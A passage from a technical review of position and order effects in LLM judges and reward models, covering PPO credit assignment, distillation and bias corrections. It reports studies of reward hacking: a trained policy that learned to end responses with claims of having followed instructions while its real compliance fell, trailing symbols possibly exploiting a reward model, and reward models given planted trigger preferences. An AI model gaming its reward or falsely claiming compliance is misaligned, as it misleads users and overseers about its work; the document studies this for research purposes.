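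Formatting explained a large part of the rent in the Qwen policy after 600 steps of reinforcement learning, but none of the rent under best-of-N selection. Best-of-N can choose only among responses that the starting model already writes, while reinforcement learning can make a rare feature common. A reward model could therefore look safe in a best-of-N test and still teach a policy to favor certain endings.

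### Endings that learned rewards encourage

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives a clearer example of an ending that became more common in training. It examined a policy trained with Rubric-ARM as the judge, using IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with checkable instructions such as word limits. After training, 133 responses ended with a summary or an assessment of the response itself, up from 10. Of these, 56 included a claim to have followed the instructions, up from one.

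The share of prompts on which the policy actually met every requirement fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. With a different learned judge, only 17 responses had such endings, so training on a judge's scores doesn't always produce this habit.

The Rubric-ARM judge was stable when the two answers swapped places. But a swap test moves whole responses without changing the text inside them, so this stability didn't prevent the policy trained with the judge from learning to praise its own work at the end of a response. It isn't known whether the placement at the end mattered, since the same claim of compliance might have earned as much reward in the first sentence.

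In 2023, Google researchers reported in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that policies trained on human or AI preferences often added unnecessary periods or spaces to the end of their summaries. They suggested that this might be a way of exploiting the reward model, and removed the symbols before people rated the summaries. The reward model's score comes from the last token, so extra symbols at the end could affect it directly, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

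A reward model's preference can also be weaker in the policy trained on it. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) gave reward models a preference for a certain kind of response when a document contained a trigger. On two datasets, the trigger raised the reward for that kind of response by 0.48 and 0.53, but the effects in the trained policies were only about 0.08 and 0.12. The paper describes this as 17% to 23% of the original signal. These percentages compare a reward with a policy's behavior, so they are only a rough guide.

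This result is consistent with the spread of lists and bold text, because lists are easy to add to almost any response, while the planted preference applied only when the trigger was present. A policy also learns more from a preference if it samples both versions often enough for the difference in their scores to be detectable. For example, a policy that always puts its caveats last can't learn that the reward model would give a higher score if they came first.

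### How training divides the credit

Even an evaluator with no position effect gives only one score for a whole response. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves it unclear which parts deserve the credit. Some algorithms give every token in a response the same credit, including group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt.

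PPO instead uses a second model, the value model, to predict the final reward from the text so far. Let V(t) be the prediction before token t, and r(t) the reward at that token, which is usually zero until the end. The credit for a token, called its advantage, is A(t):

δ(t) = r(t) + V(t+1) − V(t)

A(t) = δ(t) + λ·δ(t+1) + λ²·δ(t+2) + ...

Here δ(t) is the change in expected reward at token t, and λ sets how much later changes count toward that token's credit. With λ = 0.95, a common choice, the final reward's direct contribution halves with about every 14 tokens of distance from the end. At a token 100 places before the end, the reward's weight is 0.95^100, or about 0.006.

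This fading does little harm if the value model is accurate. Suppose a key step in a proof raises the predicted reward from 0.4 to 0.7. The token that completes the step gets a credit of 0.3, however far it is from the end. But the value model often learns from targets that fade in the same way. Early in a long response, these targets depend almost entirely on the value model's own later predictions, so an inaccurate model can be slow to improve.

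Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found a case where credit assignment favored early tokens even though the evaluator did not. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems. A program checked only the final answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was incorrect. With standard PPO, the responses quickly became shorter and accuracy fell.

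Yuan and colleagues traced the collapse to the value model, which had started as a copy of a reward model. This is common practice, since both models output a number for a text. But reward models aren't trained on unfinished responses, and the copy scored these lower the earlier they stopped, so almost every new token seemed to improve the response.

This favors early tokens because each token's credit includes a share of all the later increases in predicted reward. Suppose the predicted reward rises by 0.01 at every token, regardless of the text. With λ = 0.95, a token with hundreds of steps after it gets a credit of about 0.20, and a token with ten steps left gets about 0.08.

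Nikulkov found unreliable scores halfway through a response. These scores do no harm when a reward model judges only complete responses, but they can cause harm when a developer reuses the model to assign credit at every token.

Yuan and colleagues first trained the value model on responses from a fixed policy, using λ = 1 so that the final reward didn't fade. This stopped the collapse in length. They then kept λ = 1 for the value model and used a smaller λ for the policy. On problems from the AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, standard PPO scored 5.6%. Training the value model beforehand raised this to 29.4%, and using separate values of λ raised it to 41.9%. GRPO scored 35.8%.

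The last improvement may not show that fading is harmful. The 29.4% run has the same results on three of four measures as a run that used λ = 1 for both models. If they are the same run, the improvement came from letting credit fade in the policy's updates. The policy did much better with λ = 0.95 or 0.99 than with λ = 1, probably because the smaller values made the updates less noisy. So a developer can't both remove position effects in credit assignment and get the best policy just by turning off the fading.

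Chen and colleagues propose dividing the reward among sentences before dividing it among tokens. They replace each sentence with alternatives and measure how much the response's score changes. They warn that dividing a noisy score too finely can make training less stable. If a reward model overreacts to final sentences, a method like this would give those sentences a larger share of the reward, which could pass the bias to the policy more directly than dividing the reward equally would.

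### Early and late tokens in distillation

Position also matters in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher model's predictions. In on-policy distillation, the student generates a response and the teacher provides a target at every token. A reward instead scores the whole response, so distillation results don't show how an evaluator weighs the parts of a response.

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Using the teacher's targets for only the first 30% of each response worked about as well as using all of them. The student learned very little from the targets for only the last 30%.

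The likely reason is that the student's mistakes leave the teacher working from unfamiliar text. The more of a solution the student had written before the teacher took over, the less likely the teacher was to reach the correct answer. Giving early tokens more weight helped a larger student learn faster. After ten training steps, its AIME 2025 score was 6.9 points higher than with equal weights, but the advantage was only 1.7 points by the end of training.

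In *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern when the student and teacher were the same model and only the teacher had the correct answer in its prompt. They looked at places where the teacher was unsure of the next token, inserted its suggestions into the student's solution and let the student finish. Suggestions that led to wrong answers were concentrated near the start. Giving later tokens more weight raised scores by 1.0 point on AIME 2024 and 1.1 points on AIME 2025, but made no difference on an easier test.

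The evidence that early targets are unreliable is thin, since only eight of the 279 places led to wrong answers. But both results can be right. A teacher that doesn't have the answer may become less reliable as the student's errors accumulate, while one that has it may suggest early steps that the student can't complete. Which tokens are most useful therefore depends on the teacher.

### The missing experiment

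Fein and colleagues measured position effects in five reward models but didn't examine whether policies learn such biases during RLHF. They say the starting model, training algorithm and sampling method could all affect the outcome.

The closest result comes from *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), which trained small models on mathematics questions with a curriculum that favored option A. Several then chose A more often on MMLU questions, which weren't part of the training. On one test prompt, the most affected model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose a harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. The original model and the version trained on an unbiased curriculum almost never chose it in either position.

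This shows that a policy can learn to favor a position and apply that preference to unrelated questions. But the bias came from the curriculum, not from a learned evaluator. A reward model that favors the first option in a list might have a similar effect, though probably a weaker one if the correct answer's position varies during training.

Researchers could test the whole path by combining existing methods. They could take responses containing a safety warning that makes sense anywhere in the text, and use them to add about a hundred preference pairs in which the preferred version has the warning at the end. They would train a reward model with these pairs included, then move warnings around in new responses to confirm that it favors late ones. Next, they would train one policy on this reward model and another on one trained without the extra pairs, and compare where the two policies put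 their warnings. They would also count the warnings, because a policy might learn to write more of them without changing where they go.

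## How well can order effects in LLM judges be corrected?

Developers can remove most of an LLM judge's order effect by showing it every pair of answers in both orders and combining the results, which doubles the number of judgments. Training a judge to be consistent avoids the second judgment, but many verdicts still flip when the order changes. Scoring each answer separately removes answer order from the prompt but produces ties. None of these methods reliably makes a judge more accurate, and a judge can give the same wrong verdict in every order.

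### Combining the two orders

The simplest rule keeps the verdict if both orders agree and records a tie if they don't. In the earlier example, A is slightly better than B (s = 0.5) and the judge favors the first position (b = 0.8), so A has a 79% chance of winning when it comes first and 43% when it comes second. A judge that always gives its more probable verdict picks A in one order and B in the other, so the rule records a tie. This discards the information that 79% is much further from 50% than 43% is.

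Averaging the two probabilities keeps it. The average is 61%, close to the 62% that a judge with no order effect would give. Averaging the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), does even better, because the order term cancels exactly:

((s + b) + (s − b)) / 2 = s

Here the two log-odds are 1.3 and −0.3, which average 0.5. The table also includes a judge with a much stronger order effect, as large as the one *BayesJudge* estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5.

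| Rule | b = 0.8 | b = 2.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Count disagreement as a tie | Tie | Tie |
| Average the probabilities | A, 61% | A, 54% |
| Average the log-odds | A, 62% | A, 62% |

When the only verdicts are A and B, averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds always pick the same winner. The choice matters only to a developer who uses the margin, for example as a training label. Log-odds magnify small differences near 0% and 100%. Probabilities of 99.9% and 99.99% are almost the same, but their log-odds are 6.9 and 9.2, so one overconfident reading can outweigh the other.

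The tie rule does less harm if the judge samples its verdicts at random and the developer only needs an average over many comparisons. In the example, A wins in both orders 33% of the time, B wins in both 12% of the time, and the rest are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives A 61%, the same as averaging the probabilities. Dropping the ties would give A 73% of the remaining verdicts, which overstates its lead.

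The loss can be severe for single pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that Llama 3 8B's two verdicts differed on 76.2% of 1,120 pairs, so the tie rule would produce a winner for less than a quarter of them.

The order term can vary between pairs, for example by being larger when two answers are close in quality, and still cancel as long as it has the same size in both orders of a given pair. It doesn't cancel if its size depends on which answer comes first. Suppose A contains citations, and the judge gives the first answer a bonus of 0.8 when that answer is A but only 0.2 when it is B. If quality alone would give A log-odds of 0.5, the log-odds in the two orders are 1.3 and 0.3. Their average is 0.8, which gives A a 69% chance of winning. Further swapping of this pair can't distinguish the extra 0.3 from a real difference in quality.

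### Using the judge's probabilities

In March 2025, Wang and colleagues tested whether it matters if a developer combines the two orders before or after choosing a verdict. One method takes the judge's most probable verdict in each order and then combines the two verdicts. The other averages the probabilities across the two orders and then takes the most probable verdict. The judges could pick either answer or call a tie. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, where a tie earns half a point.

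| Judge | Written reasoning | Decide, then combine | Combine, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 56.7% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 52.4% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 88.1% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | No | 89.3% | 90.3% |

Combining the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict raised Llama's accuracy by about 14 to 16 points at no extra cost. When swapping the order changes a judge's verdict, the two verdicts cancel out, but the probabilities still show which verdict was more confident. GPT-4o gained little, partly because its verdicts changed less often.

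Averaging first also reduced intransitivity, where, for example, A beats B and B beats C, but A doesn't beat C. Without written reasoning, 21.8% of Llama's triples on MT-Bench were intransitive when the judge decided first, compared with 2.3% when the probabilities were averaged first.

Written reasoning makes a judge's probabilities less useful because the judge usually assigns nearly all the probability to the answer its reasoning favors. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's verdicts in the two orders differed by an average of 0.086 with reasoning and 0.087 without. But the mean squared difference was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without, so reasoning made small shifts less common and complete reversals more common. When a verdict reverses completely, averaging the two orders gives little more than a tie.

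Writing out their reasons still helped the smaller judges when they had to name the better of two answers. One of them, Prometheus-2-7B, fell from 69.7% to 48.8% when it gave no reasons.

### What the second reading gains

In a 2026 paper also titled *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared several corrections on five judges. The swap correction counted disagreements as ties. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the human labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs and about 200 LLMBar pairs.

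| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, swap | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

The swap helped a little on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar, and Soumik advises against it on benchmarks like LLMBar. But much of the harm comes from the scoring, and the judge hasn't become worse at telling the answers apart. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie always counts as wrong. If a judge's verdict changes with the order on 20% of pairs, judging those pairs in one order gets about half of them right by chance, and turning them all into ties lowers accuracy by about 10 points. Giving half a point for each tie would remove most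 of that loss.

A better prompt can reduce the number of disagreements. When Soumik combined the swap with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's ties on MT-Bench fell from 32.8% to 12.5% and its agreement with people rose to 69.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0%, the highest in the study, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Most of Claude's improvement probably came from the prompt, since reasoning alone raised its agreement to 65.2% and the swap alone raised it by less than a point.

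Soumik also concludes that position bias is now negligible, because the judges showed almost no preference for either position when both answers were identical. That test is too easy, since judges that call identical answers a tie can still favor one position when the answers differ.

For *LCES*, an essay-scoring study, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) had five models compare 5,000 pairs of essays per topic. They ran each pair in both orders, counted a pair as a tie if the two results disagreed, and trained a small network to turn the results into scores. The table shows agreement with human graders, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. ASAP contains essays by school students, and TOEFL11 contains essays by learners of English.

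| Judge | Flips, ASAP | Agreement, ASAP | Flips, TOEFL11 | Agreement, TOEFL11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% | 0.611 → 0.617 | 51.4% | 0.510 → 0.536 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.8% | 0.630 → 0.635 | 39.0% | 0.588 → 0.608 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 0.661 → 0.670 | 23.8% | 0.628 → 0.633 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.8% | 0.633 → 0.630 | 10.5% | 0.664 → 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 0.649 → 0.653 | 17.0% | 0.648 → 0.645 |

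The correction helped the least consistent judges most and barely changed the results for GPT-4o. Even Mistral-7B, which flipped on about half of the TOEFL11 pairs, gained only 0.026. The gains were probably small partly because the pairs were already in random order, so the order effect acted mainly as noise, much of which averages out over thousands of comparisons. The correction also doubled the number of judge calls. Using those calls to compare twice as many pairs once each, in random order, might have worked as well.

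### Ranking a whole list

Judging every pair in both orders takes many prompts when there are many answers. Six answers make 15 pairs, or 30 prompts. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rank whole lists. They told it either to rank the answers directly or to compare every pair first, each in one order only, and then write the ranking. The position figures are correlations between an answer's place in the prompt and its place in the judge's ranking, where 0 means no relation.

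| Test set | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, pairs first | Position, direct | Position, pairs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 86.1% | 82.2% | 0.118 | 0.092 |
| RM-Bench | 69.9% | 62.4% | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| MT-Bench | 86.8% | 83.7% | 0.056 | 0.041 |

The direct ranking was more accurate on all three test sets, although it was more biased by position. A developer who chose the prompt with the smaller order effect would have chosen the less accurate one. The Nectar result is weaker evidence than the others because GPT-4o also supplied the correct labels there, in a separate pairwise test.

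The order effect in a direct ranking is small enough that repeating the ranking a few times with the answers in different orders might correct most of it. Rotating a list of six answers so that each appears once in every position takes six prompts, far fewer than the 30 needed to compare every pair in both orders.

### Training a judge to be consistent

Training can reduce order effects without requiring the judge to read each pair of responses twice. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama judges on 22,000 pairs. Each pair had a known winner because the worse response either answered a distorted version of the user's request or gave a wrong solution to a mathematics problem.

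They tried three versions of the training with the 8-billion-parameter model:

- Each pair appeared in one random order, and the judge earned a reward of 1 for a correct verdict.
- Each pair appeared in both orders in the same batch, with the same reward.
- Each pair appeared in both orders, and the judge earned the reward only if it was right both times.

The table shows the results on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 response pairs with objectively correct labels. The last column is calculated from the other two.

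| Training | Right in both orders | Verdict flips | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 44.1% | 25.7% |
| One order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 25.0% |
| Both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% |
| Both orders, must be right twice | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% |

Showing both orders made no difference to the flip rate here. The stricter reward cut it by about 8 points, but only about 5 of those points were verdicts that became correct in both orders, and the other 3 were verdicts that became wrong in both. Accuracy in a single order didn't improve with the stricter reward (58.4%, compared with 59.2% for the ordinary one).

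The stricter reward also had less effect on JudgeBench, where it lowered the flip rate only from 27.7% to 26.0%. The judge trained with the ordinary reward was 12 points more accurate in the first of the two orders, while the one trained with the stricter reward was more accurate in the second by the same margin. This suggests that the stricter reward reversed the judge's position preference on these pairs instead of removing it.

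*Writing-Zero* describes a pairwise reward model for creative writing whose position bias also changed direction during training. Its developers, at Alibaba, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 1,000 pairs in both orders. Claude gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time. The developers kept the 500 pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on Claude's written judgments. Although this data was perfectly balanced, the new judge favored the second response.

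Reinforcement learning on pairs in both orders then moved the judge's share of first-place verdicts towards 50%. The share still varied from batch to batch, so the developers added a weight to the training updates. For a correct verdict in favor of the first response, the weight is

verdicts for the second response in the batch / half the batch size

and for a correct verdict in favor of the second response, the two positions trade places in the formula. If the judge picks the first response in 60 of 100 comparisons, correct verdicts for first responses get a weight of 0.8 and those for second responses get 1.2. The judge therefore learns more from the verdicts it gives too rarely. The weighting visibly reduced the variation between batches.

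A judge that picks each position equally often can still give inconsistent verdicts, since it could favor whichever response comes first on half of the pairs and whichever comes second on the rest. It can also be inaccurate. The finished model picked the right response in 57.5% and 54.8% of pairs on its developers' two writing tests, compared with 50% for guessing.

Developers with access to a judge's internals can instead use PINE, described earlier, which makes the verdict independent of the order. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide that access.

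### Shuffling the rubric

Averaging over different orders also works for the order of scores in a rubric. Xu and colleagues averaged each judge's grades over ten orders and measured how well the averages correlated with human grades. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%, so the benefit comes mostly from changing the order, not from averaging more grades.

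Random orders did about as well as the balanced rotations described earlier, so the orders don't need to be carefully balanced. The balanced design was clearly better than ten readings in the usual order in eight of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly those with strongly biased judges. In the other four, a developer would pay for extra readings and gain little.

Changing the prompt is cheaper but less effective. An instruction to ignore the order of the scores had almost no effect on the bias. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third, but it remained statistically significant in 11 of 12 cases. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) also found that none of the corrections it tested eliminated position bias in models that sort texts into ordered categories. Settings that worked well in one case didn't always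 work in another.

Shuffling the scores also leaves the order of the criteria unchanged, and shuffling both multiplies the number of possible orders.

### Scoring each response alone

Scoring responses separately avoids order effects, but the judge can give both responses the same score. Wang and colleagues found that when judges graded responses from 1 to 9 without written reasoning, using the most probable grade produced a tie on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B. Averaging the grades, weighted by their probabilities, broke most of these ties and picked the right response on about 70% of them.

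The table shows how this average compares with the most probable grade, with and without written reasoning.

| Judge | Most probable, reasoning | Most probable, no reasoning | Average, reasoning | Average, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

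The probability-weighted average of the grades did better in every case, and leaving out the reasoning improved it by a mean of 6.5 points. Reasoning concentrates the probability on one grade, so the average adds little information to the grade itself. For a small judge, averaging without reasoning is therefore the best of these options, and it also takes the least compute because the judge writes only a single grade. But it requires access to the judge's probabilities.

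Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge of this kind on the same 22,000 pairs. The judge scored each response separately and earned a reward when the better response scored higher. On PPE Correctness, the 8-billion-parameter version ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and tied on 9.4%. They conclude that it beats the pairwise judge, which was right in both orders on 43.9% of pairs.

That comparison favors the judge that scores each response separately, because it gives the pairwise judge no credit when its verdict flips with the order, even though one of the two verdicts is right. If ties and flips both count as half right, the separate judge scores 58.5% and the pairwise judge 58.3%. The separate judge left far fewer pairs undecided, but it ranked 37% of all pairs wrongly, while the pairwise judge got 27% wrong in both orders. On JudgeBench, the same calculation puts the separate judge about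 3 points ahead.

A judge's separate scores can also disagree with its direct comparisons. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts it as a conflict, for example, when two responses both score 4 but the judge prefers one when it sees them together. The equal scores may hide a real difference, or the preference may come from the order.

### Consistent but wrong

A judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict in both orders, so its flip rate is zero even though it is wrong whenever the shorter answer is better. Swapping the answers can't reveal this bias because it doesn't change their lengths.

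For this reason, some researchers report "consistent accuracy", which counts a verdict as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses this measure for its trained judges. It is stricter than ordinary accuracy, but it can be misleading on its own. When a judge must pick a winner and each pair has one correct answer,

consistent accuracy = average accuracy − flip rate / 2

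A judge with 60% accuracy and a 40% flip rate has a consistent accuracy of 40%, meaning it picks the right answer in both orders on 40% of pairs. If training cuts the flip rate to 10% and leaves accuracy at 60%, consistent accuracy rises to 55%, but the share of pairs the judge gets wrong in both orders also rises, from 20% to 35%.

The remaining errors may also be harder to find. When a verdict flips with the order, a developer can see that it is unreliable and have a person or a stronger model recheck the pair, but a consistent error gives no such sign. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), which trains models to give the same answer in different orders, reports accuracy, consistency and consistent accuracy separately, so readers can see whether a judge has become more accurate or only more consistent.

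Adding other judges doesn't always expose these errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 of the most confident mistakes by Decider, a model that returns a choice without writing any text. When three language models graded the same items, their median grade matched Decider's wrong answer in 73 cases.

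## How well can position effects in reward models be corrected?

Position effects are harder to correct in reward models than in LLM judges, and researchers have tried to correct them much less. Removing position information from a model's activations greatly reduced the effect of option order in one older reward model, but usually did little for newer ones. A training method from 2026 makes scores meaningful partway through a response, which can show where a score rises or falls but doesn't make the model weigh all parts equally. No published correction seems to target position inside a single response.

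### Why swapping the answers doesn't help

Averaging over both orders can't help a standard reward model, because the model scores each response separately. It would pass every swap test even if its scores depended only on the first sentence of each response.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 LLM judges and seven reward models for 12 biases. Moving the better answer from first to second place reversed 8% to 53% of a judge's correct verdicts. The paper marks this test as not applicable to the reward models.

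Shuffling can still help when the user's question contains a list of options. A developer could score the same response under several orders of the options and average the scores, as Xu and colleagues did with rubrics. This takes extra passes through the reward model, and the developer first has to find the options in ordinary text. Moving a paragraph within a response, however, produces a new response, which may be worse. Researchers have therefore tried to change the reward model itself.

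### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues corrected option order without retraining. For questions that list the options in a sentence, their method has four steps:

1. Write each question twice, once with the correct answer listed first and once with it listed last. The response is the same both times.
2. Record the hidden state for each version. This is the vector at the last token, just before the layer that turns it into a score.
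3. Average the hidden states in each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, which researchers call a probe.
4. For each new response, subtract the part of its hidden state h that lies along p, then score what remains.

In symbols, with m for the averages:

p = (m_first − m_last) / ‖m_first − m_last‖

h_new = h − α(p·h)p

The constant α sets how much to remove, and Fein and colleagues used α = 1 for position. For lettered options, they built a direction for each of the four places and made them perpendicular to one another so the subtraction wouldn't remove anything twice. Most datasets needed only 500 examples.

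Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, which average (5, 4) for answers listed first and (2, 0) for answers listed last. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). The final layer adds the first number to half of the second.

| Place of the answer | Hidden state | Score | Part along p | Corrected state | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 3) | 5.5 | 4.8 | (1.12, −0.84) | 0.7 |
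| Last | (1, −1) | 0.5 | −0.2 | (1.12, −0.84) | 0.7 |

The five-point effect disappears because the two hidden states differ only along p. But the subtraction also removes any information about quality that lies along p. If a better response had a first number 0.5 higher, the correction would shrink its lead from 0.5 points to 0.2.

Real hidden states are less regular than this. Because the final layer is linear, the method guarantees that correct answers get the same average score in both positions, at least on the examples used to find p. It doesn't guarantee this for each question. It also ignores the wrong answers, whose scores may depend on their positions in the list. Either problem can leave a gap in accuracy.

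### How much the probe reduced the effect

The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between listing the correct answer first and listing it last, before and after the correction. PlausibleQA tests factual knowledge, and BigBench is a mixed set of tasks.

| Reward model | GSM8K | PlausibleQA | MMLU | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.2 → 8.7 | 12.8 → 2.3 | 19.1 → 18.2 | 24.1 → 21.3 |
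| Skywork-Llama-8B | 24.3 → 19.1 | 3.1 → 3.1 | 1.8 → 1.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 18.2 → 16.2 | 2.2 → 3.3 | 3.1 → 1.5 | 7.4 → 7.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.5 → 2.5 | 4.0 → 3.8 | 2.1 → 2.1 | 9.5 → 9.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 4.4 → 2.4 | 9.5 → 7.9 | 3.3 → 5.5 | 21.1 → 19.9 |

All five gaps shrank on GSM8K, but most of the improvement came from DeBERTa. The average gap for the four newer models fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. On the other datasets, their gaps barely changed, although Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's gap on MMLU and AllenAI-Llama-8B's gap on PlausibleQA grew by a statistically significant amount.

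Results with lettered options were similar. On GSM8K, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, while Skywork-Llama-8B's went from 7.6 to 7.7.

Fein and colleagues class position as a "low-complexity" bias, meaning that a simple linear correction can handle it. As evidence, they trained a linear classifier to predict an option's position from the hidden states, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, AUROC fell from 0.889 for the first classifier to 0.511 for the second, which is close to chance. Yet the correction lowered that model's standard deviation on GSM8K only from 17.2 to 16.0 points. Removing the position information that a linear classifier can read can therefore leave most of the bias in place.

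The correction reduced accuracy on ordinary comparisons only slightly. Fein and colleagues report that mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, although their figures for the five models average 69.6% after the correction. Most of the loss came from DeBERTa, which was already close to guessing and dropped from 26.4% to 24.3%. The three Skywork models changed by 0.1 points or less.

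The scores changed much more than the rankings. Skywork-Qwen-8B's average lead for the better response on RewardBench 2 shrank from 10.7 to 6.9 points. That benchmark doesn't test option order, so the position direction must also carry information that helps separate good responses from bad ones.

### Would the correction hold up in training?

A smaller gap between scores affects a policy trained on them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that multiplying every reward by a constant c has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight β by c. If the correction shrank all rewards to 65% of their former size, it would be like raising β by 54%. The policy would stay closer to its starting point and learn less of every behavior the rewards encourage, including behaviors unrelated to position. A fair comparison of policies trained with and without the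 correction would need to rescale the rewards first.

Fein and colleagues tested best-of-N selection only with a probe for length, and they didn't train policies on the corrected rewards. With 64 candidate answers to each GSM8K question, the length probe raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% and nearly eliminated the correlation between length and reward among the candidates. Whether the position probe would also help with selection is unknown.

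In the same test, an older method that adjusts rewards for length across a whole dataset looked better than it was. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, it cut the overall correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and among those responses the average correlation was 0.12, slightly higher than the 0.10 without correction.

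Training to fix one problem can also cause others. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama policy with GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, and subtracted 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response. The responses became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and didn't change on multiple-choice questions. Neither side effect appeared without the length penalty, so the penalty must have caused them.

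Correcting one bias in a reward model can shift the training pressure to another feature, which Lamparth and colleagues call "reward bias substitution". They prove that results on a fixed test set can't distinguish a successful correction from one that causes this shift or makes the responses worse, because the trained policy writes responses unlike those in the test set. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed reported enough evidence to rule out these two failures.

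They recommend testing a correction with at least two starting models, under best-of-N or policy training, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. A correction for position would need the same checks. If a reward model gives higher scores to both late caveats and long responses, removing the first effect might just lead the policy to write longer responses.

### Making partial scores meaningful

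Nikulkov proposes a different kind of change, called temporally coherent reward modeling (TCRM). TCRM requires the score at each token to predict the final score:

r(first k tokens) = E[r(whole response) | first k tokens]

The right-hand side is the average final score over the ways the response might continue. If a half-finished answer will end up scoring 8 half the time and 2 the other half, its score at that point should be 5.

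TCRM adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss for each response. The lookahead term, weighted at 0.01, is the sum of squared differences between each partial score and the final score. The smoothness term, weighted at 0.1, is the sum of squared differences between neighboring scores.

Suppose a response of four tokens has the scores 1, 2, 4 and 5. The lookahead term is 16 + 9 + 1 = 26, and the smoothness term is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. Together they add 0.26 + 0.6 = 0.86 to the loss. Squared error is useful here because the single prediction that minimizes it is the average, which is the required value.

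Both terms treat the later score as fixed, so training pulls earlier scores toward later ones. Nikulkov says this protects the accuracy of the final score, but with only the lookahead term and a weight of 1, the paper's reported final accuracy was 72.8% when the later score was fixed and 83.8% when it wasn't. At the small weight Nikulkov chose, the two versions were equally accurate.

The table compares standard training with TCRM. The first two columns of results give accuracy on unseen pairs from the Skywork preference data, using the score at the last token or halfway through each response.

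| Base model | Last token | Halfway | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% → 84.2% | 48.0% → 63.5% | 22.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% → 86.5% | 52.3% → 57.6% | 28.7 → 37.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% → 90.4% | 52.0% → 74.3% | 47.4 → 53.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% → 93.6% | 60.1% → 88.7% | 72.2 → 71.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% → 93.6% | 60.1% → 88.9% | 73.4 → 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% → 92.5% | 51.1% → 84.7% | 67.3 → 68.1 |

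The halfway scores improved greatly, but final accuracy hardly changed. The gains on RewardBench 2 were large only for three of the Qwen models, and the 14B model did slightly worse. The high halfway accuracy of the largest models is consistent with the truncation results of Qi and colleagues.

### Does TCRM remove unequal weight or reveal it?

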